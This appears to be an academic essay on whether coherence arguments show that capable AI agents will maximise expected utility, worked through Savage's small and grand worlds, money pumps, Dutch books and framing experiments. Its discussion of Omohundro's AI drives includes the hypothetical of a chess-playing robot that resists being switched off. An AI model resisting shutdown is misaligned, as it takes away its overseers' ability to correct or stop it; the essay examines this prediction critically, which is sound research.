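# Do coherence arguments show that AI agents will maximise expected utility if coherence holds only within a model?

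## The coherence argument about AI and the model it depends on

A coherence argument, in decision theory, is an argument that an agent must keep its beliefs or choices consistent in some stated way or suffer an avoidable loss. Since about 2008, writers on AI safety have used such arguments to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. They reason that a capable system will not keep throwing away things it values, so it will come to act as an expected-utility maximiser. The choices of such an agent can be described as maximising the probability-weighted average of one utility function, which is a numerical scale of how good the possible results are. The theorems behind this prediction concern choices inside a model, meaning a fixed list of things that might be true and a fixed list of possible results. Real agents, human or artificial, use many models, most of them crude. An agent can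 be consistent inside each of its models but inconsistent across them, or consistent inside a single model that is wrong. It is not obvious that the prediction holds in either case.

### Expected utility in one table

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette. A sixth egg may be rotten, and the cook must either use it or waste it. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) listed the result of each act, depending on whether the egg was good or rotten. The numbers in brackets, which are added here, show how much one cook might like each result.

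| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (7.5) | five-egg omelette (8) |

Suppose the cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9. Breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, compared with 8.8 for the saucer and 7.55 for throwing the egg away, so the cook should use the bowl. At a probability of 0.8, the bowl falls to 8 and the saucer to 8.6, so the cook should use the saucer. The two are equal at 7/8. Below 0.4, the cook should throw the egg away, because it is too likely to be bad to justify washing the saucer.

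In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) writes the general rule for the expected utility of an action a as EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(sₐ). The sum runs over the states s, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in s, and U(sₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in s. Bales notes in passing that the states may be coarse-grained.

Savage defined the parts of the table precisely. The world is whatever the person is concerned about, such as one egg, a dozen eggs or the whole history of the universe. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act. The philosopher Johanna Thoma observes that such tables have been the standard way to set out a decision ever since.

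The table above derives a choice from probabilities and utilities, whereas Savage's main result derives probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts alone. Preferring f to g means roughly that the person would take f if those were the only two options. Savage laid down seven postulates for these preferences. One is that they form an ordering. Another makes precise what he called the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican wins the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrat wins, should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage proved that if preferences satisfy all seven postulates, there is a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence such that the person prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The preferences determine the probabilities completely,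 and the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. Mathematicians call a result of this form a representation theorem.

The theorem does not strictly apply to the egg table, because one postulate requires that the agent be able to divide the world into ever less probable events. Adding an endless series of coin tosses to the table would meet this requirement. The theorem also does not establish what goes on in the agent's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the probabilities and utilities derived from someone's preferences need not match the person's actual beliefs and desires. Nor does the theorem show that an agent who violates the postulates will lose anything. It shows only that an agent who satisfies them can be described as maximising expected utility, so any reason to obey them has to come from somewhere else.

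### A money pump and a Dutch book

Savage's own reason for avoiding cyclic preferences was close to introspection. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h, and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he easily reversed one of the preferences. An agent that feels no such discomfort needs a different reason, such as the one the money pump provides.

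In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagined a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays the waiter a penny to change it to pineapple. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the diner accepts each time. The diner ends up with mushroom again, a penny poorer. No set of scores for the three toppings could produce these choices, because onion would have to score higher than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushroom, and mushroom higher than onion.

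A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. It exploits the agent's degrees of belief, whereas a money pump exploits preferences. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent believes a proposition and its negation each to degree 0.51. The agent will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets collects $1.02 and pays out $1. According to the Dutch book theorem, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit in this way against any agent whose betting prices break the rules of probability.

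Some Dutch books are harder to spot. Yudkowsky gives an example with three tickets, restated here in terms of rain and a cricket match. An agent will buy or sell each ticket at a fixed price. The first pays $1 if it rains and is priced at 60 cents. The second pays $1 if the match is cancelled, with the price refunded if it doesn't rain, and is priced at 70 cents. The third pays $1 if it rains and the match is cancelled, and is priced at 20 cents. Each price looks reasonable alone, but the first two imply that the third should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 cents. An opponent who sells the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third gains $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match is played.

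### From a lost penny to a prediction about AI

The step from such examples to machines goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that self-improving AI systems of almost any design will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate the rational agent of economics. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the same paper, summarises the reasoning. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to exploitation, by which he meant that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel. Competitors have an incentive to find such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection push agents towards rationality, but only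 against weaknesses that some rival is currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would consider every possible vulnerability and remove each one unless the repair took too many resources. Omohundro argued that the limit of this process is an expected-utility maximiser.

The theorem does not establish that last step. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, accepts that a non-maximiser will predictably lose assets in some circumstances, but denies that this directly implies a drive to become a maximiser. Something has to connect the possibility of loss with a change in the system.

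Yudkowsky generalised the argument and drew a more careful conclusion. He pointed to a large family of results, which he called coherence theorems, that all seem to lead to probabilities and utilities. The page *Coherence theorems* on Arbital, the online encyclopedia for which he wrote his essay, defines them as theorems according to which beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way X or else incur a penalty Y. Yudkowsky conceded that his own demonstrations fell short of proofs, and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He therefore predicted only that if an advanced AI is not doing anything that people can recognise as running in circles, it will look to them, at least approximately, like an agent with consistent probabilities and a utility function. This is a weaker claim than Omohundro's prediction about what a machine would do to itself.

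Both versions use the idea of a dominated choice, meaning one for which some available alternative is at least as good in every state and better in some. In these terms, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent whose choices do not fit expected utility will, in some situations, make dominated choices.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not make dominated choices.
3. So sufficiently capable AI agents will choose as expected-utility maximisers.

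Bales sets out a version that uses a representation theorem that takes probabilities as given and needs only four axioms. The agent can compare any two options (completeness); its preferences do not run in circles (transitivity); a small enough chance of something worse does not outweigh every gain (continuity); and mixing the same third prospect into two options does not reverse the preference between them (independence). The premise about loss then needs a separate argument for each axiom, showing that agents who violate it will accept a series of trades with a guaranteed loss. Bales thinks the premise fails as it stands, because nobody has found such an argument for continuity. In support of the premise about capable agents, he cites the work that developers will put into making their systems competent, and competence seems to require not being exploitable. How far training pushes systems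 that way is an empirical question. He also adds a condition that the bare argument lacks, that knowing an AI maximises expected utility should help people predict what it will do.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage proved his theorem for a grand world, a complete description of everything that could matter to a person, and he knew that no person has one. In a grand world, the person makes only one decision, which is how to live. People make their actual decisions in what he called small worlds, which ignore some distinctions. If one egg in a dozen is brown, a world that describes only that egg has two states, rotten and good, while a world that describes the whole dozen has 2¹² = 4,096. The single state "the brown egg is rotten" in the smaller world covers 2,048 states of the larger one.

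Savage explained the difficulty with two proverbs. To follow "Look before you leap" to its limit, a person would have to choose now a detailed policy for the rest of their life, taking into account every way the world might be. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no one could do it, and people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. What people do is closer to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". They artificially confine their attention to a world small enough for them to plan everything within it. Savage built his theory on the first proverb and relied on the second to make it usable. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for choosing these small worlds, and suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience, with no sharp general principles to guide it. On a strict reading of these passages, the theory applies only where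 an agent can work out in advance what it would think after every piece of news it might receive.

The simplification affects consequences as well as states. In Savage's example, a man named Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. In the simplest analysis, Jones compares three certain enjoyments. But the convertible is worth having mainly if he gets to take his holiday somewhere warm, neither car is worth having if illness in the family is about to drain his savings, and either car is better than cash if inflation is coming. A sure consequence in the small world, such as getting the convertible, is therefore an act with uncertain consequences in the grand world.

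So a small world can seem complete to someone reasoning within it and still hide uncertainty. Savage asked when reasoning within it would still give the right answers. He called a small world a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world, and a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the seven postulates, whether or not they agree. He found to his surprise that satisfying the postulates guarantees agreement in utilities but not in probabilities. A person can therefore obey every postulate in a small world and act there on probabilities that differ from those they would assign in the grand world.

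An agent has model-relative coherence when its choices satisfy the axioms within one small world, whether or not they do so in any other. It shows cross-model inconsistency when its choices are coherent within each of several small worlds but fit no single probability and utility function over all of them. Omohundro touched on cross-model inconsistency in his lecture, without developing the point, when he said that irrationality in the whole often comes from a conflict between two or more local rationalities.

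### Where the model enters the argument

The axioms apply to preferences between acts, and acts are defined only relative to a list of states and a list of consequences, so a violation may disappear when the lists change. Savage gives an example. A man going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and prefers the bathing suit. If he learned that the picnic would not be near water, he would prefer the racket. If the consequences are owning the suit and owning the racket, he violates the postulate that the ranking of consequences must not depend on the state. Savage's answer was that the modeller had chosen the consequences badly. The real consequences are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the others swim, and the man's preferences over those are consistent.

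The same freedom appears in a dispute that Yudkowsky discusses. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90% chance of $5 million, yet would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million than a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, so holding both preferences violates independence. Yudkowsky describes a game in which a player with these preferences loses money. A switch starts at A, the certain $1 million, and can be moved to B, the 90% chance of $5 million. A coin toss decides whether the player gets nothing or plays for whatever the switch shows. The player pays a penny to move the switch to B before the toss and, if the coin allows play, pays another penny to move it back. The player would have done better to leave the switch at A, however the coin fell.

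That holds if the consequences are sums of money. Someone might reply that the second penny bought a minute free of the fear of ending with nothing. Yudkowsky grants that people can value such feelings and that this does not fit the formalism, but he thinks it is an unwise reason to act on with millions at stake. He may well be right about that, but the disagreement is over what counts as a consequence, and no axiom settles it. However, if an agent may add a new consequence every time it is caught in a violation, no behaviour will ever count as one, and the premise about loss has no content. The argument therefore needs a list of consequences that is detailed enough to include what the agent cares about but still rules out some behaviour.

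Domination depends on the list of states as well. In the egg table, a cook who does not mind washing a saucer does at least as well by breaking the egg into the saucer as by throwing it away, whichever state obtains, and does better if the egg is good. Throwing the egg away is therefore a dominated choice. But if "good" is split into "good" and "looks and smells good but carries salmonella", it is no longer dominated, because in the new state using the saucer leads to a night of illness. Neither the egg nor the cook has changed, so whether an observer records throwing the egg away as a blunder or as caution depends on which table the observer uses.

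Refining a table can also reveal a loss. The agent with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.51 sees nothing wrong with either ticket if it considers each in a separate small world, where it pays 51 cents for what it takes to be a 51% chance of a dollar. The two-cent loss appears only in a table that includes both tickets. The claim that capable agents avoid dominated choices therefore depends on whose table is meant: the one the agent used, one that joins several of the agent's tables, or the observer's. Yudkowsky's version of the forecast, which is about what looks coherent to humans, uses the observer's. Even Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument for expected utility, starts from a given set of possible worlds and a utility function on outcomes, according to Arbital's summary. It then shows that every undominated strategy amounts to starting with some prior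 probabilities over those worlds and updating them on the evidence.

The argument's conclusion also holds only within a model. Savage's theorem, applied to a small world, yields a probability and a utility function for that small world. Applied to twenty small worlds, it yields twenty such pairs, but it does not show that they are parts of a single pair covering all twenty. The prediction about AI depends on whether they are, because the alarming behaviour comes from utility functions that cover much of the world. Omohundro's best-known illustration is a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off, since it cannot play chess without power. The inference is sound for a robot whose states include the plug and the person walking towards it, but a program whose states are board positions could maximise expected utility over them perfectly and have no preference about the plug.

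### Three questions about any case

So far, "loss" has meant several different things. A sure loss occurs in every state, like the two cents on the pair of tickets. A dominated choice need not lose anything. An agent that takes a free $1 when it could have had $2 in every state has made a dominated choice but is still better off than before. An expected loss is a loss on average under the true probabilities. Suppose a coin is fair and an agent prices a $1 ticket on heads at 60 cents and a $1 ticket on tails at 40. The prices add up to a dollar, so no Dutch book exists, and the agent is coherent. Anyone who knows the coin is fair can still sell it heads tickets at 60 cents, and the agent will lose ten cents per ticket on average, though it will gain on about half of them. Coherence arguments in the strict sense concern sure losses and dominated choices. A coherent agent can suffer expected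 losses indefinitely if its model is misspecified, meaning that the model misrepresents how observations or outcomes depend on the true state of the world.

If an agent is coherent only within its models, the first question is whether those models disagree. Two small worlds may differ in every detail and still fit a single probability and utility function. If the models do disagree, the next questions are whether anyone can profit from it and whether the agent then faces a sure loss, a dominated choice or only an expected loss. The last question is whether fixing the problem would require a single utility function. The bettor who prices each side at 51 cents can escape the bookmaker by cutting one price to 49 cents, without changing what it wants.

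## Different odds for the same event in two small worlds

Suppose an agent thinks tomorrow is equally likely to be cold or mild. A unit of firewood is worth 2 to the agent on a cold day and 1 on a mild day, while a dollar is worth 1 on either day. These numbers cover everything the agent cares about, so they describe its grand world. The stakes are small, so a second unit of wood or a second dollar is worth as much as the first.

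Now suppose an observer studies the agent through bets whose only prize is firewood. A ticket that wins one unit if it is cold has an expected utility of ½ × 2 = 1. A guaranteed unit has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. The agent will therefore trade up to two-thirds of a unit for the ticket, and an observer who assumes that firewood is equally good in any weather will conclude that the agent assigns a cold day a probability of 2/3. If the observer repeats the study with dollars, the inferred probability is 1/2.

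| Prize | Worth if cold | Worth if mild | Worth for certain | Worth of a ticket on cold | Price of the ticket, in units of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewood | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Dollar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

Savage showed that a small world with finitely many consequences inherits three of his seven postulates from the grand world, including the ordering and the sure-thing principle. The other four also hold for firewood. The agent prefers more firewood to less in either weather, so it prefers some prizes to others, and its ranking of them does not depend on the state. Which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on how much firewood is at stake. Adding coin tosses satisfies the last postulate, as it did for the egg table. The same checks work for dollars, so the agent is coherent in both small worlds, although it gives the event a probability of 2/3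 in one and 1/2 in the other.

### Why the deviant probability does no harm

Savage gave a formula for the probability that such a small world yields. Let P be the grand-world probability, B an event, and h and g a better and a worse prize. The small-world probability is then

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where E(h − g) is the average gain from having h instead of g, and E(h − g | B) is the average gain if B happens. With one unit of firewood as h and nothing as g, Q(cold) = ½ × 2 / 1.5 = 2/3. With a dollar as h, it is ½ × 1 / 1 = 1/2. The small-world probability is higher than the grand-world one for events in which the prize is worth more than usual. Savage's own illustration was more abstract, a square of equally likely points with its vertical lines as the small-world states, but it works the same way.

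The formula also explains why utilities in the small world are correct even when the probabilities are wrong. The small-world utility of a unit of firewood is its average worth, 1.5. Multiplying by the deviant probability gives 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, the correct worth of the ticket on cold weather. The ticket on mild weather is worth 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5, also correct. The agent could forget that the value of wood varies with the weather, remember only the numbers 2/3 and 1.5, and go on choosing among firewood bets exactly as before.

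The two probabilities agree when the average gain from the better prize is the same whichever event happens. Savage thought an ordinary lottery meets this condition, because the numbers drawn affect a person's life only through the prizes. He also thought people run little risk of being misled by a small world with a deviant probability. But he could not find a usable way to test for such a world without taking the idea of a grand world very seriously, and he called this "ground for caution".

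The agent's choices alone cannot establish that it really believes 1/2 and that 2/3 is an artefact of the firewood. Suppose a second agent believes in a cold day to degree 2/3, values firewood at 1.5 in any weather, and values a dollar at 0.75 on a cold day and 1.5 on a mild one. For each prize in each kind of weather, probability times utility is the same for both agents (for firewood on a cold day, 2/3 × 1.5 = ½ × 2), so they make identical choices. For the second agent, the dollar bets give a probability that differs from its belief. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of this difficulty. Aumann and Jacques Drèze both pointed out that Savage's theorem picks out a unique probability only if we assume that the utility of a consequence does not depend on the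 state.

### Two prices for one ticket

A bookmaker who notices the two prices may try to sell at the higher one and buy at the lower one. The bookmaker sells the agent a firewood ticket on cold weather for two-thirds of a unit of wood, and buys a dollar ticket on cold weather from the agent for 50 cents. If the day is cold, the agent gains a third of a unit of wood, worth 2/3 in utility, and loses 50 cents, worth 1/2, for a net gain of 1/6. If the day is mild, the agent loses two-thirds of a unit of wood and gains 50 cents, for a net loss of 1/6, so it breaks even on average.

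No set of tickets will produce a sure loss. The agent accepts a trade only if the trade does not lower its expected utility, and it judges firewood trades and dollar trades by the same grand-world probabilities and utilities. When the stakes are small, the effect of several trades on expected utility is the sum of their separate effects, so no set of accepted trades can lower expected utility. A sure loss would lower it, because the agent would lose in both kinds of weather.

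The bookmaker may still make a sure profit. Suppose firewood sells elsewhere for $1 a unit in any weather, and only the bookmaker can trade there. On a cold day the bookmaker gains 50 cents on the dollar ticket and buys the missing third of a unit for 33 cents. On a mild day the bookmaker loses 50 cents on the dollar ticket and sells the surplus two-thirds of a unit for 67 cents. Either way the profit is about 17 cents. The agent has not made a mistake, since it has exchanged firewood on mild days for firewood on cold days, when it wants firewood more. If the agent could use the same market, it would never value a unit at $2, because it could always buy one for $1, and its firewood price for the ticket would fall to 1/2. A rival's riskless profit therefore does not prove that the agent has wasted anything. This weakens Omohundro's picture of markets as a force that finds and removes irrationality,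 because rivals can also exploit behaviour that doesn't need correcting.

The agent might instead quote 2/3 in one setting and 1/2 in another for the same ticket, which pays $1 if it is cold. It might use one model of the weather for questions about heating bills and another for questions about picnics, much as language models can give different odds for one event when a question is reworded. The agent is still coherent within each setting, since it prices the ticket on mild weather at 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second, so the two prices add up to $1 in both. But an opponent can sell the agent the cold-weather ticket for about 67 cents in the first setting and buy it back for 50 cents in the second. The agent then loses about 17 cents whatever the weather.

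Buying at 2/3 is acceptable only if cold weather has a probability of at least 2/3, and selling at 1/2 only if it has a probability of at most 1/2, so no single probability makes both trades acceptable. This is real cross-model inconsistency, which the firewood agent only seemed to show. To prevent the loss, the agent has to quote the same price for the ticket in both settings, but it need not compare the ticket with everything else it might own.

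An agent that gives the same event different odds in two small worlds therefore loses something only if the same goods can pass between those worlds. To someone who needs to keep warm, firewood on a cold day is a different good from firewood on a mild day, even though the two look the same.

Whether others can exploit an agent that uses different odds for the same event also depends on which odds it buys on and which it sells on. *Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* (Gyntelberg and Hansen, 2004) describes an investor who treats buying a risky asset and betting against it as belonging to different small worlds. When thinking about buying, the investor gives the asset a 1/6 chance of turning out to be worth the higher of two values. When thinking about betting against it, the investor puts that chance at 1/3. If the two values are $60 and nothing, the investor will buy below $10, bet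 against the asset above $20, and do neither in between. With a single probability and a utility proportional to money, an investor would do one or the other at every price except one. This investor uses different odds for what an outsider would see as one event, but buys on the low odds and sells on the high ones, so no one can sell the investor the asset at a high price and buy it back at a lower one. The agent with the weather ticket bought on the high odds and sold on the low ones.

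### When are two tickets the same?

The law of one price holds that identical goods sell for the same amount, since otherwise traders would buy where the price is low and sell where it is high. In practice, it is often hard to establish that two goods are identical. One example is prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens, so the prices can be read as probabilities. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) covers more than 100,000 events on ten major platforms and documents large, persistent price differences between matching contracts. It attributes these differences to the lack of any shared, machine-checkable way to establish that two contracts concern the same event, and argues that fees, delays and thin trading do not fully explain them.

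For example, one platform might settle a contract on a ceasefire when the parties sign it, and another when the fighting stops. A trader who buys one contract and sells the other could lose both bets. Even when the wording matches, the trader cannot cancel a contract on one platform against a contract on the other. Prices therefore pool information within each platform but not across them, and the problem is worst for prominent events that take a long time to resolve. A visible gap between two sets of odds can survive even though many people would like to profit from it, but since many traders set these prices, the gap does not show that any one of them is inconsistent.

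A gap can also survive because people misjudge how assets move together. *Correlation Misperception in Choice* describes investors who maximise expected utility, except that they may be wrong about correlations. Such an investor can value a pair of assets differently from a single asset that pays the same total in every state, so someone who offered to swap one for the other could profit. But *Correlation Concern* (2021) shows that such opportunities can go unexploited even in equilibrium, when nobody sees a reason to trade differently. The paper suggests that this misunderstanding may help explain why many people own no shares and why investors hold too few foreign ones.

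### Coherent in the grand world, incoherent in the small one

An agent can also be coherent in its grand world and look incoherent in a small one. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its wealth, and its only asset is an umbrella stall that will bring in 100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Rain has a probability of 1/2, so the agent's expected utility is ½ × √100 = 5. A free ticket that pays 44 if it rains would raise this to ½ × √144 = 6. A free ticket that pays 44 if it stays dry would raise it to ½ × √100 + ½ × √44, or about 8.3. The agent therefore prefers the second ticket, although both pay the same sum with the same probability.

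By varying the prize and adding a third ticket, an observer who doesn't know about the stall can rule out one possible guess, that the agent thinks rain is unlikely. The third ticket pays if a spinner unconnected to the weather lands on a segment covering 30% of its face.

| Ticket | Expected utility if it pays 44 | Expected utility if it pays 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Pays if it rains | 6.0 | 10.0 |
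| Pays if it stays dry | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| Pays on the spinner | 6.3 | 9.1 |

The agent would rather bet on the spinner than on rain when the prize is 44, but would rather bet on rain when the prize is 300. In the observer's small world, where the consequences are sums of money won, it appears to think that rain is both less and more likely than 30%. This violates Savage's postulate that the choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the prize. Unlike the firewood bets, these choices fit no single probability of rain, even though the agent has maximised expected utility throughout.

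The problem arises because the ticket and the stall depend on the same event. If the stall's income depended on a coin toss instead, the tickets on rain and on dry weather would be equally good, and the agent's choices would maximise expected utility in the observer's small world. Bordley and Hazen (1992) make the general point in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* that Savage's axioms make it optimal to maximise expected utility within a small world only if the lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Without independence, the axioms imply that the agent should maximise something more complicated. In special cases, this is equivalent to following rules that other theorists had proposed as alternatives to expected utility, including one that ranks gambles by their average and spread, and one that allows for elation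 when a result beats expectations and disappointment when it falls short.

An agent's odds for an event can also change when it treats the prizes as evidence. If a stranger at a fair offers $1,000 on a red card and $1 on a black one, a sensible person may suspect that the pack contains few red cards. *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion* shows that an agent with this kind of suspicion can maximise expected utility and still act as though it followed one of the rival rules.

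The owner of the stall will accept trades that look foolish to an outsider. For example, it would give up 88 in rain to receive 44 in dry weather. This costs the owner 22 on average, so the other party can expect to profit, but it raises the owner's expected utility slightly, from 5 to about 5.05. The trade works like fire insurance, which also loses its buyer money on average.

The stall is a problem for Yudkowsky's prediction about how an advanced AI will look to people, since it shows that an agent can have consistent probabilities and a utility function and still look inconsistent to people who see only part of its affairs. An observer could explain any odd choice by supposing a hidden stall, much as they could by adding new consequences, but the stall explanation can be tested. If the owner sells the stall for a fixed sum, its preference for the dry-weather ticket should disappear.

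### Fitting two small worlds together

When two small worlds share an event, an agent's choices in them can fit a single probability only if the event has the same probability in both. Gyntelberg and Hansen's theory builds on this by applying axioms like Savage's to each small world separately, so that each has its own probabilities and utilities, and then adding two axioms to connect them. The first requires a sure consequence to be equally good in every small world where it appears, which gives all the small worlds a common utility function. The second covers comparisons of bets across small worlds, and it implies that an event they share has the same probability in each. The firewood agent does not fit this theory, because it values a unit of wood and $1.50 equally when either is certain, but prefers the wood when it would get the prize only in cold weather.

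Even these axioms do not guarantee a single ordinary probability over everything, as Gyntelberg and Hansen show with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both preferences, because if red is more likely than black, "red or yellow" must be more likely than "black or yellow". Gyntelberg and Hansen place black and yellow in different small worlds and value the bets using a theorem from the mathematics of quantum physics. This gives 1/3 for red, 1/6 each for black and yellow, and 2/3 for "black or yellow", which matches the preferences.

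They note that they are modelling how a person perceives the urn, not the urn itself, but a bookmaker could still exploit that person. If the person sells tickets at these values, each paying $1 if its colour comes up, the three tickets bring in 67 cents and the person must pay out $1 whichever ball is drawn. The person is coherent in every small world and has one utility function for all of them, but is sure to lose 33 cents because the three tickets pay in the same money on the same draw. Chew and Sagi (2008), in *Small worlds*, also describe people whose probabilities are consistent within each small world but not necessarily across them, and use the idea to explain why someone might treat equally likely risks differently depending on their source.

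Small worlds with nothing in common are easier to combine. Suppose an agent bets on the weather for apples and on football for pencils, and is coherent in both. We can always treat the weather and the football as independent, and add the utility of the apples to the utility of the pencils. This gives a single probability distribution and a single utility function that fit every choice the agent made in either small world. But they would fit just as well if the pencils counted for ten times as much, or a tenth as much, because the agent never had to give up an apple for a pencil. An observer could therefore call the agent an expected-utility maximiser over both domains and still be unable to predict how it would choose between apples and pencils.

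Qiu and Ahn (2021), in *Uncertainty from the small to the large*, work out how much more one can learn when the two decisions interact. They consider two small worlds with different states and different prizes, and assume that nobody observes a bet that depends on both states at once. They characterise the choices that fit one joint probability over the two sets of states and one joint utility over pairs of prizes. Such choices determine the joint utility and the probabilities within each small world, but they determine the correlation between the two worlds only for some prizes.

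Suppose rain and a home win each have a probability of 1/2, and the agent thinks there is a 0.4 chance of both. It already holds a ticket that gives it a right glove if the home side wins, and it must choose between a ticket for a left glove if it rains and one for a left glove if it stays dry. If one glove is useless without the other, the first choice gives it a pair with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1. It chooses the first, which reveals that it thinks rain and home wins tend to occur together, though neither ticket depends on both. Qiu and Ahn prove that if the prizes complement each other at all, the agent's choices determine the joint probability exactly. If the prizes are an apple and a pencil, each worth the same with or without the other, the correlation makes no difference to any choice. The agent then needs no opinion about the correlation until someone offers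 it a ticket that gives a prize only if both events happen.

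## Two gambles chosen separately

An agent can also choose badly across small worlds even when it knows the odds in both. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to read two decisions together and then choose an option in each.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
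| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Second | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Of the students, 73% chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. But A and D together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, whereas B and C give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which leaves you $10 better off whether you win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined gambles to another 86 students, all of them chose B and C.

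The money was imaginary, but real money made little difference. When the sums were divided by 50 and one participant in ten played for real money, 60% of 126 people chose A and D and 6% chose B and C. Economists call the habit of judging each choice alone narrow bracketing, and judging the combined result broad bracketing.

### One utility function applied twice

The firewood agent assigned different odds to the same event in its two small worlds. In this example, the odds are fixed, and even the utility function can be the same in both decisions. Suppose the utility of gaining x dollars is √x and the utility of losing x dollars is −2√x.

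| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A | √240 = 15.5 |
| B | 0.25 × √1,000 = 7.9 |
| C | −2√750 = −54.8 |
| D | 0.75 × (−2√1,000) = −47.4 |

The agent chooses A and D. It is coherent in each small world, but it applies the function to the change in money from each decision, not to the total. If it applied the same function to the total, it would prefer B and C (−37.1) to A and D (−37.5). If the two gambles were also drawn separately, it would most prefer B and D (−33.6).

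No utility function that rises with total money can rank A and D above B and C, so choosing A and D is cross-model inconsistency relative to total money. However, the agent maximises expected utility if a consequence is a pair of results, one from each decision, and the utility of a pair is the sum of the two separate utilities. The agent must then care which decision the money came from. Gaining $240 in one and losing $1,000 in the other has a utility of −47.8, while losing $760 in one and nothing in the other has a utility of −55.1, though both leave the agent $760 poorer. People could have such preferences, but the 86 students who saw the totals gave no sign of them.

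### Worse in every state, or worse in distribution

Whether choosing A and D is dominated in the strict sense depends on whether one spinner settles both gambles. If it does, so that B pays exactly when D costs nothing, then B and C leave the agent $10 better off than A and D wherever the spinner stops. With two separate spinners, there are four states.

| Gamble B | Gamble D | Probability | Total from A and D | Total from B and C |
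|---|---|---|---|---|
| pays | costs nothing | 1/16 | +$240 | +$250 |
| pays | costs $1,000 | 3/16 | −$760 | +$250 |
| pays nothing | costs nothing | 3/16 | +$240 | −$750 |
| pays nothing | costs $1,000 | 9/16 | −$760 | −$750 |

In the third state, the agent who chose A and D is $990 ahead, so B and C is not better in every state. It is still better in distribution, meaning that for any sum, it gives at least as good a chance of ending up with that much or more, and for some sums a better one. An agent that cares only about how much money it gets, and how likely it is to get it, has no reason to choose A and D. But an argument that rules out only choices that are worse in every state does not rule out A and D in the version with two spinners. Neither version involves a sure loss, since A and D may win $240. Whoever takes the other side of the gambles gains an extra $10 on average from the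 agent's mistake.

### Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem

The loss can be much larger than $10. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that the agent finds exactly as good. For the agent with square-root utilities, the certainty equivalent of B is only $62.50, because √62.50 = 7.9. The average result of B is $250, so the agent would give up $187.50 on average to avoid the risk. Economists call this difference the risk premium. D is the same gamble as B with $1,000 subtracted from each result. Its average is a loss of $750, but the agent finds it as good as a sure loss of $562.50. The risk premium of D is therefore −$187.50, which means that the agent likes risk in the second decision, although it dislikes risk in the first.

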